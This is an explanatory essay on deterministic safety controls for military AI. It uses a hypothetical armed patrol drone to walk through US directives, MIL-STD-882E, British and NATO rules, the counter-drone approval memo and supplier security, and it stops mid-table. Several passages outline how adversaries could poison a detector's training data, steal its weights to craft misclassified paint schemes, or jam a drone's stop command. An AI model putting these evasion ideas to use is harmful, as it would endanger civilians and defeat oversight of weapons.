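# Security and Safety of Military AI Systems, and Whether Deterministic Controls Can Be Trusted

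## What a deterministic control is and where it sits in a military system

Military AI systems are weapons, vehicles and command software in which a trained model does part of the work. The model may be an image detector that picks vehicles out of a video feed, a learned flight controller, or a language model that drafts intelligence reports. Armed forces already use many such systems. The deployed systems listed in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) include Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it), and Project Maven, a US programme for targeting and command.

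The AI component of a military system is the part trained on examples, and nobody can tell from its millions of numerical weights what it will do with a new picture. Engineers surround it with ordinary software and hardware that follow fixed rules, such as staying inside a boundary, staying below a set speed, or releasing nothing until two separate messages have arrived. A deterministic control is one of these rules. It is written in advance, outside the AI component, and people can work out and check its response to every input. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, calls such guardrails the foundation of trustworthy autonomy (his employer, Parasoft, sells tools for checking code). He may be right, but that leaves open which dangers a fixed rule can contain and under what conditions.

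### An armed patrol drone

Imagine a drone that patrols a strip of land twenty kilometres long and five wide outside a military base, for up to two hours at a time. It carries one small missile. Its sensors are a camera, a thermal camera, an altimeter and a satellite-navigation receiver, and a radio link connects it to an operator.

Each camera frame goes to the detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a score, such as "armed truck, 0.91". A planner uses the boxes to work out where to fly next and whether to propose an attack. The autopilot turns the planner's route into movements of the throttle and control surfaces, many times a second. The last component is the weapon release, an electrical circuit that arms and fires the missile. A mistake near the start can affect every later step. If the detector labels a shadow as a truck, the planner may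 send the aircraft toward it and then propose an attack.

The split between planner and autopilot exists on real aircraft. In July 2026 the US Air Force published two sets of technical standards, announced in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. Slides from the Center call for "strong isolation" between the parts that keep an aircraft safely in the air and the parts that carry out the mission. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) describes how one uncrewed fighter, Anduril's YFQ-44A, switched from another company's autonomy software to Anduril's own during a single flight. Replacing the patrol drone's planner would also remove any height limit inside it, so the limit belongs on the flight side, where it would remain.

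### Where a fixed rule can act

| Control | What it does on the patrol drone | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Turns back any route that crosses the edge of the strip, or blocks firing outside it | The drone's estimate of its own position |
| Speed and altitude limits | Hold the autopilot's commands within a set range | Airspeed and height readings |
| Time limit | Ends the patrol, or cancels permission to fire, after a set period | A clock |
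| Permitted target types | Blocks an attack on anything outside a list | The detector's label |
| Release interlock | Keeps the firing circuit open until set conditions hold | Arming and firing messages, and their order |
| Stop command | Aborts the attack or the whole mission | A message from the operator |

The right-hand column matters because a control can work as designed and still allow a wrongful attack if the information it checks is wrong. A clock is hard to interfere with, but an enemy can jam or imitate the satellite-navigation signals that give the drone its position. The list of permitted targets is the weakest control because the fact it checks comes from the AI component. If the detector labels a school bus "armed truck", a rule that allows attacks on armed trucks will correctly apply that label and let the attack through. The list stops the drone from attacking an ambulance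 that the detector has recognised, but not one that it has mistaken for a permitted target.

The US Defense Department's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends most of these controls. It advises engineers to limit how long safety-significant autonomous functions run, where they operate and how far they can influence the vehicle's movement. It is stricter about weapon release. AI should have no control over firing circuits, and firing should require at least two independent, validated messages in the proper order, each produced by a separate action of whoever controls the system. Under these rules, the patrol drone's planner could propose an attack but could not complete the firing circuit by itself. The guide also recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly on its own command pathway, so that one fault cannot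 disable both.

Blocking a missile release is fairly simple because doing nothing is usually an acceptable result. Blocking a flight command is harder. An aircraft still has to go somewhere when a turn is blocked, so the designer needs a second, simpler controller to take over, which is the idea behind runtime assurance. Somebody also has to decide in advance what "safe" will mean at that moment. The department's guide includes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state, which was to spin until the fuel ran out. A remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative. In another example, an aircraft loses its command link and flies out of range because nobody programmed a return point.

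The guide coins the term "deterministic checkpoint" for the places where something reviews the software's plan before or during its execution. The term is wider than "deterministic control" because it also covers review by a human operator. A person may well be better at judging whether an object on the screen is an ambulance, but no one can work out in advance how a person will respond to every input.

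### Safety and security

The US Defense Department's guide defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. In engineering practice, safety work deals mainly with faults and misjudgements, and security work with harm that an adversary causes deliberately. Two of the guide's examples show the difference. In one, an unmanned ground vehicle loses communications on a slope, keeps rolling and hits people or other vehicles. In the other, an attacker takes over an unmanned vessel and orders it to ram its host ship. The attack is a security failure, and the collision that follows is a safety failure, even though the engine and rudder work as designed.

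An adversary could also cause the accident on the slope by jamming the radio. A rule that applies the brakes whenever the link drops would help whether the link failed by accident or was jammed. The same rule is useless against the hijacking, because the link still works and the commands look valid. The defence there has to check who sent the command or enforce a forbidden zone around the host ship that no command can lift.

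Harm can occur without an attacker or a broken part. Camacho describes cases in which the sensors, code and model all perform as built but the outcome is still unacceptable, typically because the conditions of use differ from those of development. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

The US Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines "failure" to include malfunctions, coding errors and human error as well as cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. This broad definition makes sense for a commander, since an attack on the wrong people is equally bad whatever the cause, but engineers need to distinguish random faults from deliberate attacks. A fault rate of one in a million flights describes the risk reasonably well when the fault is random, but it no longer means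 much once an enemy learns which input triggers the fault, because the enemy can supply that input on every flight.

### What "deterministic" means

A neural network with fixed weights is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, which a computer can repeat exactly. Trade writing often explains the need for fixed rules by saying that AI is "nondeterministic", which is wrong if taken literally. Camacho makes the usual claim that classical software produces the same outputs from the same inputs and deep-learning models do not.

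Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 1000.8 rounds to 1001. Different chips and software versions may add in different orders. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across chip architectures for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines. The paper also cites measurements by Pham and colleagues in which new library versions alone, on identical hardware, changed a model's accuracy.

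The variation disappears, though, when the order is fixed. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that a large matrix multiplication on the neural engine of Apple's M1 chip gave identical bits in repeated runs, as did smaller test networks, some of them over 200 repeats. For language models, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results when the hardware model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stay the same. Changing how many requests the machine handles at once could still alter the answer.

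That last effect explains much of the variation users notice in chatbots. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes it from the deliberate randomness many language models use to choose their next word. Engineers can remove both. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab did so in September 2025, obtaining bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one language model, though the first version of its method reduced processing speed by roughly 61.5%. Making the patrol drone's detector deterministic is easier, because it does not pick words at random or share its chip with other users' requests.

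The drone seems unpredictable because it never gets the same input twice. Two passes over the same truck produce two different sets of pixels. The US Defense Department's guide describes nondeterministic software as software that can give different answers on different executions of the same *scenario*, but one scenario can produce many different inputs. Camacho's examples, small changes in lighting or noise, are also changes of input. A chart in the guide labels the outputs of AI "chaotic", which is a better word than "nondeterministic" because in mathematics a chaotic system follows exact rules and still magnifies tiny differences.

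Repeatability alone is therefore little reason to trust a component. A frozen detector that mistakes a particular image of a bus for a truck will do so every time. For a deterministic control, people must also have specified its behaviour in advance and verified that the finished device meets the specification. The guide asks for all three properties when it tells designers that limits on learned behaviour must be "defined, deterministic, and verifiable".

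Nobody specifies the detector in this sense. Its makers choose the training images and the training procedure, but no document states which arrangements of pixels count as an armed truck, so there is no complete specification to check the network against. Testing every case is also infeasible, because the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits. A geofence must also handle an unlimited number of possible positions, but a short geometric argument covers all of them.

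Conventional code can fail simply because it was not adequately verified. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. The flight computer processed the resulting error message as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. The faulty module aligned the instruments on the launch pad and had no function in flight. The software was deterministic and used no AI, but the engineers had not adequately checked it for Ariane 5. A geofence copied from one drone to another could fail for the same reason.

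### Who selects the target

How much a weapon relies on fixed rules depends on the operator's role. The US Defense Department's directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. If the patrol drone is remotely operated, a person actively controls it, and the detector at most draws boxes on that person's screen. If it is semi-autonomous, it may find trucks, rank them and steer the missile, but it attacks only an individual target or a specific group that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can halt an attack.

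People often call these arrangements human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) and "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the categories depend on the operator's role and very little on technical sophistication, and that no definition has international agreement. Israel's Harpy, a munition from around 1990 that seeks out radar transmitters, is arguably autonomous, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues group it with older weapons that have simple, predictable tracking.

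The same machine can also change category without any change to its parts. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put the operator *in* the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If only a standing order requires that decision, a commander can quickly withdraw the order, whereas an interlock that waits for the operator's message is harder to set aside.

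A list of permitted target types does not make the patrol drone semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A drone ordered to attack any armed truck in the strip is therefore selecting its own targets, however short and strict the list is. Even a specific target group can scatter before the drones reach it. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm launched against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the article finds no clear answer on whether the drones may seek out and attack them one by one.

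An operator in the loop who knows what an ambulance looks like can catch the detector's mistake before it leads to a missile strike. Without an operator in the loop, nobody can, and jamming can also block the stop command. For functions where human control is not feasible, the US Defense Department's guide recommends deterministic checkpoints to keep the system within its limits of time, space and movement. Systems therefore depend most on fixed rules when nobody is present to notice that a rule has gone wrong.

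Decision-support systems fall outside this scheme because the directive covers only weapons, and these systems recommend targets or courses of action to people who decide. The distinction is becoming harder to maintain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that software which selects targets and directs drones against them should count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The US Defense Department told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

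Most of the patrol drone's controls have no equivalent in a targeting program, which has no altitude to limit and no firing circuit to hold open. The last safeguard is the person who reads the program's recommendations. A fixed rule can still remove every address on a no-strike list before that person sees them, but if a school is missing from the list, the rule will not remove it.

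## Safety rules a weapon or platform must meet

A company that wants to sell the patrol drone to the US armed forces must satisfy two main sets of safety rules. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons and specifies who must approve those weapons. MIL-STD-882, an older engineering standard, covers hazards of every kind, from fuel leaks to software bugs, and determines how much safety work each piece of software requires. Neither contains the phrase "deterministic control", but some of their requirements are very hard to meet without one.

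### What Directive 3000.09 demands of the machine

The US Defense Department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Its best-known clause is the same in both editions and requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first edition, goes through the changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations.

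No engineer could turn that phrase into a rule for a machine. A ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile leaves room for human judgement only when someone switches it on, while a patrol drone circling a truck for ten minutes leaves much more. Officials sometimes describe the clause as stricter than it is. One told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such requirement, which would be strange in a text that spends much of its length explaining how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already complained that people at the Pentagon and elsewhere keep citing a rule that does not exist.

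The clause on time and area is much closer to something an engineer can build. The current edition of the Defense Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The first edition (2012) limited only the time. Scharre takes the added limit on area to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

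For the patrol drone, this requirement comes close to requiring a clock and a geofence, because something on board has to hold the boundary and compare it with the aircraft's position. The directive leaves open where that comparison happens. A planner trained to stay inside the strip would comply if testing gave "sufficient confidence" that it did (the 2012 text had "ensure", which Scharre notes was the harder requirement). But a company that relied on training alone would have to build that confidence through repeated flights, whereas engineers can verify a separate geofence directly. A deterministic control is therefore the easiest way to comply, though not the only one. The directive also gives no figure for the time or area limit, so a commander could set them at a month and half a country.

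The older edition was stricter about lost communications. It required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if the link degraded or failed, it would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. This was effectively an interlock, since it forbade one action under one detectable condition. The 2023 edition has no such clause, so this behaviour is now subject to review rather than prohibited outright. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously, so a drone that began choosing targets when it lost its link would need approval from the top of the department. The rule about breaking off or asking the operator still applies, but a drone that has strayed outside its limits cannot ask over a jammed link and can only break off.

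### Testing and the list of operating states

The directive requires realistic testing, meaning tests against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Testers must also attack the software and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. For AI, they must also confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data.

That last demand is in tension with the requirement that any change made after the first round of operational testing go through appropriate checks that critical safety features still work. If an enemy keeps repainting his trucks, the patrol drone's makers may have to retrain the detector every few weeks, and each retraining produces an untested component. If the safety features are inside the detector, the checks must be repeated in full each time. If they are in a separate, unchanged interlock, its earlier verification still stands, provided that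 the new detector can't interfere with it. This is a better argument for fixed rules than any the directive states explicitly.

The directive also asks testers to identify any new "operating states" after a change, and warns that changes to the "state transition matrix" may mean testing the whole system again. The matrix is a table of the system's modes and the allowed moves between them. For the patrol drone, it might list patrolling, tracking, armed and firing, and show that the drone can go from tracking to armed but never straight from patrolling to firing. Engineers can write such a table for the software around a neural network, but not for the network itself, which has far too many internal states to list. Anyone who fills in the matrix honestly has therefore designed a layer of fixed rules, even if they didn't intend to.

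| Demand in the 2023 edition | Does it call for a fixed rule? |
|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement over force | No, though an interlock that waits for the operator's message is one way to comply |
| Engagements limited in time and area, with a duty to stop or ask | Nearly: it takes a clock, a boundary and a preset response, but these could sit inside the AI component |
| Clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions | In effect, yes: a stop command that works whatever the AI component is doing |
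| Checks on operating states and transitions | In effect, yes |
| System safety under MIL-STD-882E | Often, through the standard's own tables |
| AI that is robust "according to design requirements" | No: this concerns the AI component itself |

None of the rules in the table has a numerical threshold. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean never attacking. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

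### Senior review, and who escapes it

An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data once it is in service. They must also find its AI consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy, although 29 of the 64 efforts in that strategy were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

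Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again firing only at equipment
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers

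The patrol drone guards a base, and a truck counts as equipment even with a crew inside, so the drone's makers would probably seek the second exemption. I doubt they would get it if the drone attacks any armed truck it finds in a strip twenty kilometres long, because that would include parked trucks that are not attacking the base.

 

A version that fires only at vehicles charging the gate has a much better claim to the exemption. In either case, the exemption depends on an operator being able to step in, which jamming prevents.

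The 2023 edition widened these exemptions. Scharre points out that a supervised weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it defends, where they could walk over and switch it off. He also notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks, as the one for defending people is. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

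Weapons that are exempt from the review, or that receive a waiver, must still meet the requirements for testing and for limits on time and area, but no senior official outside the programme has to confirm that the geofence exists. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review and its checklist, but not the design rules, in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, the three approving officials had to request a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of four officials can request one, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct one.

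How often the review has stopped or changed a weapon is unknown. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

### The overdue revision and the bill in Congress

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. No new edition had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, and none seems to have become public since, so the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. Officials may still have written a newer one, since the military approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without any public announcement.

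The order gives only a rough idea of what the new edition will contain. The edition must fit a policy that calls for AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Either runtime assurance or an operator with a stop button and a good radio link would meet that definition.

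A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how a faster process would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego (2026) also argues that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces, which gives an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system fielded too early.

Congress could put limits into law, where the department could not remove them with a new directive. A Senate panel has approved a set of rules (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but they are not binding until a bill passes. The AI and autonomy clauses in the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 will take effect only if the House and Senate agree on a single text and the president signs it. The bill still appeared unsettled in early December 2026.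 Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that, in a memo published on December 3, the department planned to work with Congress that month on proposals for its new Autonomous Warfare Command.

### MIL-STD-882 and the patrol drone

The directive refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E, the edition of the system-safety standard that the department issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. For ordinary hardware, engineers using the standard rate a hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. They can estimate how likely a valve is to fail by measuring the failure rate of other valves of the same type. Most software is written for one application and has no such history, so, according to the standard, engineers cannot estimate its probability of failure in the same way. They instead assess how much control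 the software has over the hazard.

Severity has four grades. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. It is marginal if it could injure someone badly enough to miss at least one day of work, and negligible if any injury would cause no missed work. The grades also cover damage to property and the environment. Severity and the software's degree of control together determine the software's criticality index, which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

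| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can catch its error in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safety mechanism has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
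| Influential: it informs the operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. The directive uses "semi-autonomous" to describe who selects the target, but the term has an unrelated meaning here.

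One hazard is that the patrol drone's missile kills someone its commander never meant to attack, and its severity is catastrophic. In the first design, the AI component has sole control of the release, so the circuit closes when the planner decides to fire. That puts the component in the top row, with an index of 1.

The makers must now do four analyses, but they can't properly complete the ones covering the code and the requirements. An engineer could read every line of the detector's code without learning whether it will mistake a bus for a truck, because that depends on the weights. The requirements can't be fully analyzed either, because the detector has no complete specification. The standard still allows AI to have sole control of the weapon, but it treats the unfinished work as a high risk, which a senior acquisition official must accept before the drone may endanger anyone.

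In the second design, an independent interlock keeps the firing circuit open until the operator's arming message arrives. The AI component moves down to the second row, but its index is still 1, so for a catastrophic hazard, one interlock does not reduce the required work. To reach index 2, the design must meet the conditions of the third row, which requires something other than the AI component to complete the firing command and several independent safeguards to cover the hazard. Two separate firing messages from the operator and a geofence wired into the circuit might qualify. Even then, the designers could skip only the code analysis, which was giving them very little information.

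If the interlock runs on software, that software needs its own index, and the safe assumption is 1 because the interlock is there to prevent a death. But the software may be only a few hundred lines long, with a written specification, so engineers can complete all four analyses on it. The interlock reduces how much depends on the detector, although it does not make the detector more trustworthy.

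An interlock that relies on the detector's label, as the list of permitted targets does, would not count as independent. The geofence is independent of the detector, but it guards only against firing outside the strip. The operator is the relevant safeguard against a wrong label inside the strip. However, an operator who sees only a box marked "armed truck, 0.91" on a blurred picture is less independent of the detector than the wiring diagram suggests.

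The standard also ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. From most to least preferred, they are removing the hazard from the design, changing the design to reduce it, adding a safety device such as an interlock, providing warnings, and using procedures and training. A standing order that tells operators to check every target is a procedure, so it falls in the last group.

### Britain and NATO

The Cove, a professional-education site of the Australian Army, compares how governments describe the human role. The UK asks for "appropriate human oversight" in the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for dependable AI. A wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgement and care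 and for clear human responsibility. All of these phrases are about as hard to program as the American one.

The bigger difference is in the safety engineering. JSP 936 gives each major part of the ministry a senior officer responsible for AI and requires project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, but it leaves the existing safety rules in place. Those rules depend less on a table of tasks. The contractor must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means the makers must add a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the danger it removes. In military aviation, a named officer called the duty holder is personally accountable for the risk to life.

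That approach does not require the patrol drone's makers to fit an interlock. But they would struggle to justify leaving it out, because a switch that waits for two messages costs very little compared with the harm of firing a missile at the wrong people. A British assessor could also give credit for a single interlock, whereas under the American table it earns no credit in the AI component's index.

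A safety case is vulnerable to poor work by the people who prepare it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. The review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying. A table of compulsory tasks might also have missed the fault, but it is harder to satisfy by assuming that the aircraft is safe.

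NATO mostly leaves approval of weapons to its members, but it publishes standardization agreements that each ally may adopt, including airworthiness requirements for uncrewed aircraft and guidance on safety-critical software in munitions. The agreement on fuzes requires a deterministic control much older than modern AI. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, such as the shock of launch and the airflow afterwards. A shell lying in a truck is not exposed to either condition in the way needed to arm the fuze, so it stays safe even if nearby people or computers make errors. This kind of control cannot distinguish an armed truck from a bus, because no comparable physical event separates the two.

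### Counting delay as a risk

On September 28, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, the jammers, guns and interceptors that protect bases from small drones. ExecutiveGov describes its main rules. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If one part of the government has cleared a component or accepted a test result, others must use that work to speed up their own decisions. Where testing indicates low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days.

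A refusal requires a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the department's counter-drone work. Approvers who do not answer within 30 days are reported to the Secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) examines the corrected version, dated November 5. That version tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". It also removes a deputy general counsel's role in coordinating reviews before fielding, and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

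The principle is sound, because a base without defences is in danger every day a review continues, and an official who thinks only about the faults a review might find will always ask for more time. Suppose a month's delay leaves a base with a 2 per cent chance of an attack that the new system would have stopped, and another month of review has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would bring down a friendly aircraft one time in ten in service. The review then removes a 1 per cent chance of a crash but adds a 2 per cent chance of an attack. The base should take the system now if both would kill about as many people, but wait if the aircraft might be an airliner and the attack would wreck a hangar. These figures are invented, but an approver who follows the memo properly has to estimate real ones, and the probability of an undiscovered fault is the hardest to estimate without doing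 the review.

The old incentives were also arguably lopsided, since officials are blamed more readily for accidents than for delays. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. The memo corrects the imbalance in incentives by making refusal harder than approval, and it may overcorrect. An approver with a doubt that is hard to put into words must now defend it in writing to the task force responsible for fielding the systems.

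However, the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and authorises no compromise of public safety, according to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Much of what it speeds up is also duplicate work. For example, if the Army has shown that a jammer's transmitter does not set off nearby ammunition, the Navy learns little by showing it again.

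Borrowed approvals are less suitable for AI components. A detector that tells drones from birds at a desert base may do poorly on a foggy coast with different birds, even though the system, configuration and stated use are the same on paper. The ban on repeat reviews makes an exception for material changes, but someone has to recognise that a change in conditions, such as fog, is material. Directive 3000.09 handles this better because it lists changes in the operating environment, the targets and the enemy's countermeasures among those that can void an earlier approval. However, that provision is part of the senior review, and a supervised weapon that defends a base by shooting at drones will usually be exempt from that review. The remaining checks on such weapons are mostly the safety and legal reviews that the memo shortens.

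Gallego wrote about the directive months before the memo, but his worry about hastily fielded systems applies fairly strongly here. This is because an enemy who wants a US battery to shoot down an ally's helicopter can study the battery's detector as well as its radar.

Conditional approval lets the department field a weapon sooner without taking on all of the risk, if the condition is a fixed rule. An approver could let a new gun into service at once, provided that an interlock stops it from firing along the runway approach, and lift that restriction only after tests at the base where the gun is used. Until then, the gun could not fire at hostile drones coming in along the approach, and the commander would have to cover that direction with something else.

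## Security rules for suppliers and the dispute over who controls a supplied model

Safety approval covers what the patrol drone might do by accident. Before its makers can load its software onto a military network, they must also satisfy the US Defense Department that nobody has tampered with the software or can easily steal it. In January 2026 the department added a different kind of demand, that AI suppliers let the armed forces use their AI for any lawful purpose.

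### Getting a model onto a defence network

An enemy who copies the file containing the detector's weights can run the detector on their own computers and try paint schemes on pictures of trucks until the detector labels one a bus. An enemy who slips pictures into the training data may be able to plant that mistake in advance, and one who breaks into the update process can replace the file.

Congress addressed such risks in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering model weights, training data and source code. The risks it lists include disloyal staff, poisoned data, tampering and theft. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. Neither section specifies how a company should secure model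 weights, so suppliers depend on the framework and their contracts for that.

In practice, software needs an authorization to operate before it can go on the network. An official reviews the system's security evidence, accepts the remaining risk and signs the authorization. The department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, issued in 2025, adapts this process to AI. Engineers first rate the harm that would result if secrets leaked, data were altered or the system stopped. They then choose protections to match, test them, and keep monitoring the system after approval. For AI systems, these protections also cover the weights and the training data.

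Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, went through 18 months of vetting for the clearance that let it support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, Claude also received the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

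One check available at this stage is a fully deterministic control. A computer can reduce the weights file to a short string of characters, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of the file that the testers approved. If even one weight has changed, the hashes differ and the drone does not load the file. The check takes little computation and does not require anyone to understand how the network works internally. A match shows that the drone carries the same file that passed the tests, but that file may still contain faults the testers missed.

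A language model may also have written some of the ordinary software around the detector. The department's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since September 8, 2026, treats all such code as "unverified input". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that AI-written code must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as handwritten code, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the result.

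If a language model drafts the few hundred lines of code for the patrol drone's release interlock, an engineer has to review and approve them. The engineer should bear that responsibility, since the checks on an interlock work equally well whoever wrote the code. The danger is that the engineer might approve the code because it looks neat, without doing the checks.

Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction compares this record to a software bill of materials, the list of components that suppliers already provide. If someone later finds that a coding model tends to introduce a particular vulnerability, the department can look up which programs the model was used on.

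The coding tools must also meet security rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, for proprietary software, teams may use only AI services that were developed to the Tailoring Guide's requirements and have formal authorization. The provider must guarantee by contract that government data and prompts will not be used to train outside models, and must let designated officials audit and monitor the use of its service.

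### NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject. It requires AI to have four properties, and the White House defined each in one line.

| Property | Definition, in short | An example on the patrol drone |
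|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The detector finds armed trucks in the terrain and weather its makers planned for |
| Robustness | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | It still finds them in fog, or after the enemy repaints them |
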